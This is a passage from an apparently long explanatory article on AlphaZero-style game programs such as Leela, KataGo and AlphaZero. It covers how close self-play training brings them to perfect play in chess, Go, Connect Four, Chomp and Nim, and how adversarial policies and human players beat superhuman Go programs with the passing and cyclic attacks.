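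A tree search corrects most of these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Even the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose in 97% of cases. The network had the information needed to reject its preferred move, but choosing a move in one pass didn't use it. Training with this search would also have corrected the policy if such positions had come up, but they probably never did.

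In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a newer Leela network and found a similar mistake in a simpler position. White could checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the queen move's probability to 91.7%. Turning off an internal feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

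A tree search would have little trouble here, because it would soon try a move with a prior probability of 28.8%, and the rules engine would then report that White had won.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features that most affected the network's two leading moves in each position. On average, the two moves shared only about 7% of these features, which suggests that the network works on different candidate moves largely in parallel. Some of this separation may come from the design of the policy output, which scores each move from the activations on its starting and destination squares. In another position, Lin and colleagues found the same kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found. This second network gives some support to the earlier finding, but a few detailed examples can't show how often such look-ahead happens.

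### Chess without search, learned from Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues' main experiment tested how much of a search program's strength they could train into a network that never searches. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion estimates, or 8,864 days in total. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a transformer rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

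The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

Two details make the rating less impressive. Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer was rated only 2,299, perhaps because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more reliably and don't resign when they are losing. Also, when all of its top five moves seemed almost certain to win, the transformer sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check those positions and choose among the winning moves.

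In the tournament, the transformer was 412 Elo weaker than its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, which implies a score of about 9%. The gap between the transformer and a searching program looks smaller on puzzles than in games. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) used the same set-up with an improved training loss and closed the puzzle-solving gap with AlphaZero using 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, which also used this loss, came within 0.2 percentage points of AlphaZero on the puzzles but was 171 Elo weaker in games.

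The experiment shows that training can compress much of a search into a network. It provides little evidence about whether a bare referee is enough, because the network learned from Stockfish, which rated every legal move in every position and so gave far more information than a referee would. Stockfish's evaluation network had itself learned from an earlier version that relied on human chess heuristics.

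Leela is more relevant to the question about referees because it learned through self-play. In the same tournament, its policy alone was rated 2,292, almost the same as the largest transformer, and its value network alone was rated 2,418. So strong play without search at play time doesn't require a strong outside teacher. But the self-play games used tree search, and Ruoss and colleagues note that the training of this Leela network was not fully documented when they tested it, so it is less well-controlled evidence than a training run designed to test the point.

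### What computation the training produced

If "elicited computation" includes search at play time, the cheap referee accounts for only part of the strength, because people wrote the search procedure. AlphaGo Zero's network was far weaker without search, so its results don't show that training under a cheap referee made the network itself superhuman. The strongest chess programs still search too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on a list of computer engines in April 2026. These ratings aren't comparable with the transformer's 2,895 on Lichess, which has different players and a different rating scale.

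Search absorbed into the network's weights is a stronger case of elicitation, because nobody programmed Leela to carry information from a future move back to the present one. Jones's exchange rate between training and search suggests that more training can transfer a great deal of search into the network. But a 15-layer network does the same amount of computation in every position, whereas a tree search can run longer in hard ones and check its conclusions against the actual rules.

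A network can also find strong moves from learned patterns, without look-ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) gives the example of a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side cannot break through. The paper's network found the only drawing move and correctly evaluated the position as drawn. A network that recognises the structure can judge it at once, whereas a search may need to examine very long lines to establish that no attack works.

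Match results can't separate these kinds of computation, and even experiments on Leela's internals do so only partly. The difference matters most in unusual positions. A pattern such as "keep the king safe" can win many games in training but be wrong when a sacrifice would win, as in the forgotten puzzles. Search can correct the error only if the same network guides it far enough to reach the sacrifice's consequences.

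## How far the programs are above humans and below perfect play

Researchers can measure how close a program comes to perfect play only in endgames and small games, where an exact solver can check its moves. AlphaZero-style programs do extremely well against people, but when solvers check their moves, the results range from almost perfect to no better than guessing, depending on the game.

### Matches against people

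After AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. A sweep like this shows which player is stronger but not by how much, because a player who loses every game could be 400 Elo points behind or 4,000.

*Truth From Zero?* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 Elo above the best humans in Go and AlphaZero about as far above them in shogi, but less than 700 above them in chess. A player rated 1,500 points lower would win about one game in 5,600. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

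Handicap games measure the gap differently, by giving the human a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which means that he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the results:

| Date | Result | Moves |
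|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo had 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move. In the first game, his estimated chance of winning briefly passed 99% before he made a serious error in one corner.

Shin said before the series that it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game. Many experts also said beforehand that even one win would be a success, and some analysts suggested that a human might need a six-stone handicap. The Korea Times reports that, after winning, Shin still could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

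The handicap was worth about 18.5 points. On that estimate, KataGo gained 14 points on Shin during the second game and 7 during the third. These are net figures, because each side's mistakes offset the other's. A player who is ahead will also often give up a few points for safety.

The series only loosely bounds the gap. Two wins in three games are consistent with a true winning chance from about 9% to 99%. Shin had also studied KataGo for months. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo opened the second game with a long, intricate sequence in which one mistake can do serious damage, and Shin played more than 50 moves of it without error. By then a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to catch up.

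KataGo may also be poorly suited to giving handicaps. Its search models the opponent as replying roughly as well as KataGo would, so it does little to favor complications that only a human would find difficult. Shin noticed that it took no desperate risks even when behind. A program trained to recover from bad positions against humans might be able to give a larger handicap, and so might KataGo with more time per move. Handicap stones also don't convert at a fixed rate into winning chances in even games.

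None of this threatens the claim that KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, since the best human player needed a head start to win. (The cyclic attack, which some people have used to beat such programs on even terms, exploits one particular flaw.)

### Can perfect play have a rating?

*Truth From Zero?* also estimates that perfect play in chess would rate no more than 3,500 to 3,600 Elo, on a scale where the best program of late 2017 had 3,226. The estimate assumes that a slightly randomised version of a champion program could score 10 to 15% against any opponent. A score of 10% corresponds to a gap of 382 points and 15% to a gap of 301, which gives roughly that range.

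A reader of the post objected that perfect play is not a single strategy. If chess is a draw, a player who never makes a losing move is perfect, but may still draw with weak opponents whom a trickier player would beat. A perfect player's rating therefore depends on its opponents and on how it chooses among equally sound moves. Using a solver to count a player's mistakes avoids this problem.

### Endgames with known answers

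In chess, endgame tables give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero with the tables for all non-trivial endgames of three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, by turning a win into a draw or loss or a draw into a loss. They tested an early network, saved after 60 training updates from random play, and the strongest one from the same series. Their figures for the six four-piece endgames, about 20.6 million positions in total, give these rates of error:

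| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, none of them in the three-piece endgames. This is the best evidence that AlphaZero's method can come close to optimal play in at least part of a difficult game. Both training and search greatly reduced the error rate.

The remaining errors were more common in rare kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the tested positions with a queen against a rook were draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of those draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Search usually corrected such mistakes, although a small search sometimes replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one position where the network and a small search both chose a wrong move, the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning one.

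But four-piece positions are simple by chess standards, and Haque (2021), a master's thesis with the same title, extended the study to five pieces. Husna and Müller (2025), summarising the findings in *Analysing KataGo*, note that some five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. A program can also keep a winning position on every move and still not win, because it can shuffle its pieces without making progress until the 50-move rule allows a draw. Haque and colleagues left open how often that would happen.

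Husna and Müller ran a similar test in Go, using 22 difficult late-endgame puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Safe stones divide the board into small separate areas, so a solver can analyse each area alone and combine the results. White moves first in each puzzle and can win by half a point, but usually only one or two moves keep the win.

A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58.2% of these puzzles without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. In a second version of the puzzles, with clearer borders between the areas, the rates were 61.8% and 77.3%. As Husna and Müller increased the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one puzzle, KataGo began choosing a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when the search continued.

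KataGo did better on easier positions from the same puzzles, choosing correctly in 98.3% of them. But a game involves many moves, and when KataGo, using 500 visits a move, played such positions out against the exact solver, it kept its win in only 90.8% of games. Some of its mistakes came in long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

Berlekamp and Wolfe's puzzles are much harder than typical endgames, and Husna and Müller did not test human players on them. A mistake worth half a point or a point seldom decides a game against a human, so match results would hardly reveal these weaknesses. Husna and Müller also cite Awari, a board game played with seeds. Researchers solved the game in 2002, and the solution showed that two top programs, reputed to play almost perfectly, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

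### Connect Four and Chomp

Endgame studies cover only the last part of a game. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests AlphaZero's method on two games that a solver can analyse from the first move. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The first player can force a win by opening in the centre column. In Chomp, players start with a full rectangle of squares and take turns picking a square and removing it and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses.

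For each game, Kong and colleagues had the trained program play 60 games against itself. They also tested it on positions that they reached by random moves:

| | Games without an error | Optimal moves in self-play | Optimal moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |

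The percentages for Chomp include only positions where a winning move existed. The last column is imprecise because it covers only 34 to 56 positions per game.

The Connect Four figures make the program look worse than the endgame studies would, because the solver ranks quicker wins and slower losses higher, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as an error. In the one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the program made eight errors in 39 moves. Three of them changed only how long the game would last. The other five changed the result, beginning with the first move, which turned a forced win into a forced loss. Haque and colleagues' standard would count only those five as errors, which means the program played 87% of its moves correctly, still far from perfect.

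The training was also very short. The program played 14,000 games to learn Connect Four (20 rounds of 700), with 800 simulations a move, and half as many games for each Chomp board. DeepMind's 2017 version of AlphaZero played 21 million games to learn Go. Other research suggests that longer training would have helped. Neumann and Gros found that strength in Connect Four grows as a power of the training computation, and Jones's best Hex networks performed as well as a perfect player on boards up to 9×9. Kong and colleagues' figures therefore don't show how strong AlphaZero's method can get at Connect Four. They also tested the programs only against solvers, so it isn't clear whether the programs were superhuman.

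Lack of data is a less convincing explanation for Chomp. A 9×10 board has only 92,378 possible positions. At about 21 moves a game, the program encountered roughly 150,000 positions in training, though many must have been repeats.

The same training worked on square Chomp boards. In one printed game on a 9×9 board and another on a 10×10 board, the program found the winning move every time it had one. It first took the square diagonally next to the losing corner, leaving an L with arms of equal length. Whenever its opponent shortened one arm, it shortened the other by the same amount, until the opponent had to take the corner. On a 9×10 board, the same opening leaves unequal arms, and the opponent can win by making them equal. Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for rectangular boards. The square-board games are also a limited test, because the losing side removed only one square at a time.

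### Adding the solver's answers to the training

To find out what had held the program back, Kong and colleagues added a third term to the usual training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + L_{\text{value}} - \lambda \sum_a q(a \mid s) \log p(a \mid s).$$

Here $p$ is the network's policy for position $s$, and $q$ is a distribution from the solver that divides almost all the probability equally among the optimal moves. The new term therefore rewards the network for favouring those moves, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The search, the network and the number of games stayed the same.

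The effect was largest in Chomp. On the 10×11 board, the program played all 60 games without an error. On the 9×10 board, it made no errors in 34 of 60 games and chose an optimal move 94.8% of the time. In Connect Four, its rate of optimal moves rose only from 78.5% to 84.9%, and it still made at least one error in every game.

The Chomp results show that the network could represent much better play than it had learned from search and game results alone, so the training signal was missing something. Part of the problem may be that players often win from positions they should have lost. In the ordinary Connect Four games, the player to move won from 14.4% of theoretically lost positions because the opponent later made a mistake. Training on such games teaches the value network that these positions are good, even though the referee scored the games correctly.

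The extra term fixes this only by using an exact solver, which is not a cheap referee. Even then, the program that played perfectly from the start on the 10×11 board found an optimal move in only 82.9% of the random positions.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it finds the best move in every position. Their example is a game of Nim with one heap of two tokens and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both tokens from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a single token, so neither player can make a mistake. A program can become a champion at this game by memorising that first move, but to be an expert it has to tell whether the number of remaining single tokens is odd or even.

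A champion has zero exploitability from the starting position, while an expert plays optimally in every position. Jones's Hex matches started from an empty board, so they show only that the networks were close to being champions.

### Nim

In December 2017, a reader of *Truth From Zero?* suggested trying AlphaZero on Nim. Each move takes tokens from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last token wins, so the referee has almost nothing to check. The rule for winning is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column, which takes hardly more computation than refereeing.

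Take a game with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

```
Heap    8  4  2  1
 1      0  0  0  1
 3      0  0  1  1
 5      0  1  0  1
 5      0  1  0  1
 9      1  0  0  1
Ones    1  2  1  5
```

The columns for 8, 2 and 1 contain odd numbers of ones. To make them even, the player has to flip those three digits in one heap. Only the heap of 9 would become smaller, going from 1001 to 0010, or 2, so the winning move is to take 7 tokens from it. The opponent's next move will change some digits in one heap and make at least one column odd, and the first player can then make every column even again. When all the tokens are gone, every column is even, so the player who keeps making the columns even takes the last token.

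Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on games that started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and on larger games that added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. With five heaps, the value network learned to identify the winner in about 90% of positions. With six, it was right in just over 60%, and with seven it did no better than chance. With seven heaps, the move the policy network rated highest was barely more likely to be correct than a random one.

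Even so, the program's rating against its earlier versions generally rose in all three games, although it levelled off with seven heaps. A rise in this kind of rating therefore can't show that a program is approaching perfect play.

In the position above, the policy gave 97.4% of its probability to taking 8 tokens from the heap of 9. That move loses, because the opponent can reply by taking the whole heap of 3. The value network rated taking 8 as bad, but the program hadn't found the winning move after 4,194,304 simulations. According to Zhou and Riis's visit shares, it tried that move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in all. A search visits a winning move this rarely only if the network also underrates the position after it. The five-heap game has 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search could solve it almost instantly.

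The seven-heap program could not find a winning first move in four million simulations either. Taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13 both win, but they received only 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (Zhou and Riis also list taking 7 from the heap of 9 as a winning move, but by the rule above it should be 3.)

### Why self-play misses the rule

A column's parity is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard for a neural network to learn because knowing only part of the input doesn't help. Someone who sees three quarters of a Go board can often make a good guess at who is ahead, but in Nim a single hidden heap can change the winner. Zhou and Riis point out that the visible part then has no correlation with the correct answer. A network that accounts for most of the heaps may therefore predict no better than one that has learned nothing, so training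 has no partial success to build on.

Self-play makes this worse. When both players are weak, it is hard to predict the winner from a Nim position because almost any later mistake reverses the result, whereas in Go a large lead usually survives weak play.

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to test whether parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the neural network with a table that stored a separate policy and value for every position. With five heaps, the table reached about 80% accuracy, and its policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. In the other, they changed the rules so that each player could take tokens only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one token at a time, and the same network learned it within ten rounds of training.

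Together, these experiments make a programming error or an unsuitable board representation unlikely. But the table also got about a fifth of the positions wrong, although it could have stored the right answer for all 3,840, so the network can't be the only problem. The search in training was also small, at 50 to 100 simulations a move. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, which reads the heaps one symbol at a time, and note that a network insensitive to the order of the heaps might suit Nim better. They do not claim to prove that AlphaZero's method cannot master the game.

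Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, later gave a theoretical limit for a restricted class of networks. If a network computes for a fixed time, with limited numerical precision, and sees only the current position, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do the same computation. Such circuits can't compute parity on inputs of every length, so these networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size. With seven heaps, a large enough network could memorise all 645,120 positions, so this limit doesn't explain the failure there. Researchers have also set weights by hand to build networks that compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty at this size is in learning the rule.

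As a remedy, Riis proposes showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose the program has just left heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, with every column even, and the opponent reduces the 3 to 1. Only the column for 2 has changed, so the program can restore the balance by removing the heap of 2. It needs only the digits the opponent changed, not the total for each column. According to *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's web page about this research, a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one given both positions can learn this local rule. But the rule works only if the columns were even before the opponent moved, so it doesn't help a player who has to find the first winning move.

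Kong and colleagues tried the same idea in Chomp by giving the network the three most recent positions. It chose optimal moves 48.3% of the time on the 9×10 board and 46.3% on the 10×11 board, no better than before. They suggest that a move in Chomp changes too much of the board at once for recent positions to reveal a simple rule.

Similar failures occasionally occur in chess. Zhou and Riis constructed a position that works like Nim with two small heaps, and Leela's policy assigned a 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move. The search corrected this after examining a few positions. But in a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, even when Zhou and Riis let it examine more than a million positions. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle that Leela failed to solve after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed a single wrong first move.

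In complexity theory, Nim is a much easier game than chess or Go, yet self-play came much closer to perfect play in chess endgames than in Nim. The difficulty of solving a game is therefore a poor guide to whether self-play under a cheap referee will find the solution. It seems to matter more whether weak players' results give some indication of which positions are good. An extra queen helps even a beginner, so beginners' results can teach a network that queens are valuable. In Nim, no such advantage survives careless play, so even an infallible referee gives a learning program very little to start from.

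## Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

No exact solver can check a full game of Go, but a program trained to beat one particular opponent can find that opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues did this against their copy of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. In the latest version of the paper, from July 2023, their best attacking program wins 72% of its games even when KataGo examines ten million positions before each move, although a beginner can beat the same attacking program.

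### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against KataGo, whose network they froze so that it could not adapt. The adversary started from random parameters and learned by KataGo's own method, but only from positions where it was to move, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network has 6 blocks, compared with KataGo's 40, and one evaluation takes about 1/48 as much computation.

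When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs KataGo's policy network and samples a reply from the network's probabilities. In self-play, a program can predict the opponent's moves with its own policy because the opponent is a copy of itself, but an adversary that did this would overlook traps that work only against KataGo. On its own turns, the adversary chooses moves by the usual combination of average value and exploration bonus. The search requires running KataGo's network on arbitrary positions, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but not reading its parameters.

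These predictions are exact if KataGo plays without search. If KataGo searches, it plays better than its policy alone, so the predictions underestimate its strength. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of those positions, but this multiplies the compute needed by KataGo's number of visits. Most of their results therefore use predictions from the policy alone, with 600 visits a move for the adversary.

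A program with random parameters would lose every game against KataGo at full strength and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their strongest adversary in 28 stages. It first played an early KataGo network without search, then later networks, and finally the latest one with 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072. It moved to the next stage after winning more than half of its games, or more than three quarters in the later stages. KataGo's extra training targets helped at the start, because even a lost game shows who owned each point and what the score was.

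They produced two main adversaries, which win in different ways:

| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack | Training KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, in GPU-days | 20.4 | 2,223 | At least 15,881 |
| Share of KataGo's | 0.13% | 14% | |
| Games played | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |

The cyclic adversary trained on less than 2% as many games as KataGo but used 14% as much computation, because KataGo's long searches took a lot of computation in the later games. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits.

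### The passing attack and the dispute over scoring

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, except for some weak stones scattered there. KataGo could easily capture them but passes instead, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, an empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player, so a few leftover stones can stop KataGo from scoring a huge territory. The adversary gets its whole corner, and KataGo gets little more than its stones on the board.

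Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. One move before it lost by 86 points, its network predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average. Much simpler opponents could sometimes win the same way. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, playing without search, lost every game against a program that chose legal moves at random.

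A little search stops the attack. The 2022 version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* reported a win rate above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". When Wang and colleagues later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary won 88% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits and 8% with 16, and it could not exploit KataGo with 32 or more.

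Many Go players thought the attack proved nothing, because KataGo had won these games by the human convention of removing dead stones before the count. One participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022) wrote that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset, not KataGo. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs* thought KataGo deserved praise for playing as its human users would want rather than as the literal scoring required.

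Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. These were Tromp-Taylor rules, except that the referee removes stones from enemy territory if they could not survive even with unlimited extra moves. KataGo's network takes the rules as an input and trained on many rule sets, of which this one was at least as common as any other. Wu estimated that it made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps up to 20% counting close variants. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. One of them pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that KataGo correctly evaluates passing as a losing move if it searches a little further.

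That answers the claim that KataGo was playing by different rules. Its network mispredicted the result of the game it was actually playing. But the mistake shows little about its strategic judgement, because KataGo had a won position and needed only to keep playing. The researchers more or less accept this on FAR AI's project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, where they write that KataGo's prediction of a win is right "in a way". A critic in the LessWrong discussion added that KataGo's training could in principle have taught the network about such positions, but that they may have come up too rarely.

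To prevent the next adversary from learning the same trick, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing as long as it had a legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The restriction barely weakened KataGo in ordinary play, where the restricted program won 46% of its games against the unrestricted one. But it created a new weakness in some positions where both players should pass, and another adversary learned to exploit it.

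### How the cyclic attack works

The second adversary wins by capturing a large group of stones, so human players would agree that it has won. This is a simplified picture of the end of the attack, with the adversary playing White:

```
     a  b  c  d  e  f  g
 1   W  W  W  W  .  W  W
 2   W  B  B  B  B  B  W
 3   W  B  W  W  W  B  W
 4   W  B  W  .  W  B  W
 5   W  B  W  W  W  B  W
 6   W  B  B  B  B  B  W
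 7   W  W  W  W  W  W  W
```

The white group in the middle has a single eye, at d4, so by ordinary judgement it is dead. Black has surrounded it with a ring of 16 stones, but White has surrounded the ring, whose only liberty is e1. If Black moves first, Black can play d4, capture the eight stones in the middle and give the ring plenty of room to live. If White moves first, White plays e1 and captures the entire ring.

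In real games the rings are larger and looser, and the outcome is settled many moves before the capture. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper analysed a game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening moves were so poor that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% within ten moves. On move 20, the adversary began building a small, seemingly dead group in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly near the edges, leaving the centre to KataGo. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that linked up into a ring.

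From move 74, the adversary slowly closed in on the ring from outside, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved its stones at any time up to move 189, and the expert thought someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the way. In most of the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture.

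The ring needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12. The adversary learned the attack slowly. About 40% of the way through training, it was capturing all kinds of large groups that were short of liberties, most of them not rings. Capturing rings became its main method soon afterwards, but it began to beat opponents that used a lot of search only near the end of training.

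Its win rate falls as KataGo searches more, though slowly:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the restriction on passing. Without it, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, so the restriction doesn't explain the wins. The last two rows are less certain because they cover only 50 games each. The adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel at that setting, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Still, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with 128 visits and more than 600 Elo above the top-ranked human with 512. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware.

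### Why more search does not solve the problem

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, so the question is how much search it needs. The expert picked ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

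After training against stronger searches, however, the adversary set deeper traps, with more moves between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture. In 25 wins over KataGo at the lower setting, the ring was captured an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins over KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. The expert also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

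The weakness in the training loop described in earlier sections also appears during play. If the value network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, defending it looks like a wasted move. The search corrects this error only if it happens to follow the right line all the way to the capture, where the rules engine removes the stones.

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu proposed an explanation, most fully in the comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so to count the liberties of a long chain, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. For example, the information passed from a stone to its western neighbour might be that there are four liberties to the east. This works if the chain is a line or branches like a tree, because information about each liberty then reaches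 any given stone by only one route.

When the network counts the liberties of a ring of stones, it can go around the ring and count the same ones again. If the ring has two liberties, the count would be two after one lap, four after two and six after three, unless the network keeps track of which liberties it has already counted. Without that tracking, a ring about to be captured would look very safe. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure to explore a graph and forget to mark the points already visited.

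Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that fails only on rings is correct in nearly every game the network trains on, so training does little to push the network toward a more complicated method. Wu was over 70% confident in this general account.

In Wu's 2019 design, KataGo's liberty inputs mark only chains with one, two or three liberties. The network has to work out larger numbers itself, which may be why its prediction often collapses only when the ring is almost captured.

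The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from small changes to the board. Wang and colleagues broke the ring in existing positions by recolouring or moving one or two stones, in ways that hardly affected the score, the best moves or which groups could live. Many KataGo networks then evaluated the positions very differently. Wu reports the same result from his own tests, including some in which the inner group stayed fully surrounded after he broke the ring around it. The inner group and the general complexity of the fight are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

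Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activations on these pairs of positions. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of numbers that a layer computes for the whole board) differed strongly across the entire board, and earlier layers had no comparable difference. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe anyway. It disappeared in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the changed stone did not affect it. A later KataGo network trained on ring positions differed from the original in the same channels.

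These comparisons show where the network responds to rings, but not that it counts liberties twice. Jenner and colleagues altered Leela's attention heads to see whether its output would change, but Wang and colleagues did not run a similar test on the channels in KataGo. They also caution that the error may arise before layer 26, since the networks' activations begin to diverge noticeably around layer 16.

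Convolution is probably not the whole cause. FAR AI trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lets distant points exchange information directly, and it also lost to the cyclic attack. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The rarity of rings in self-play would affect both kinds of network, so it now looks like the more important part of his explanation.

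### Other programs, and people who copied the attack

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. During these games its search still predicted the opponent's moves with KataGo's network, so it planned for KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing.

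Wang pointed out in a forum comment that a player who won even 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world, and the adversary is nowhere near that strong in ordinary play. Wu also entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another reimplementation of AlphaZero, and found that all three misjudged them badly. The win rates therefore seem to be low more because the adversary specialised in KataGo than because the other programs understand rings any better.

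The attack transferred much better when a human played it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the authors and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo set up by other people. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits a move. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* quotes him as saying a human opponent would have found the manoeuvre "easy to spot".

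Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot a nine-stone handicap. A professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time. In ordinary play, even Shin Jin-seo, a far stronger player than Pelrine, took two extra stones against KataGo. Other players have since repeated the cyclic attack against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt, so it doesn't depend on Pelrine's skills or on a few memorised sequences.

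The adversary plays badly against people. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic version by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he beat the passing version by more than 250 points. The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It modelled its human opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much.

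A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade in real games as the players get stronger, but Wang and colleagues' result is a clear exception.

### What the losses imply about self-play

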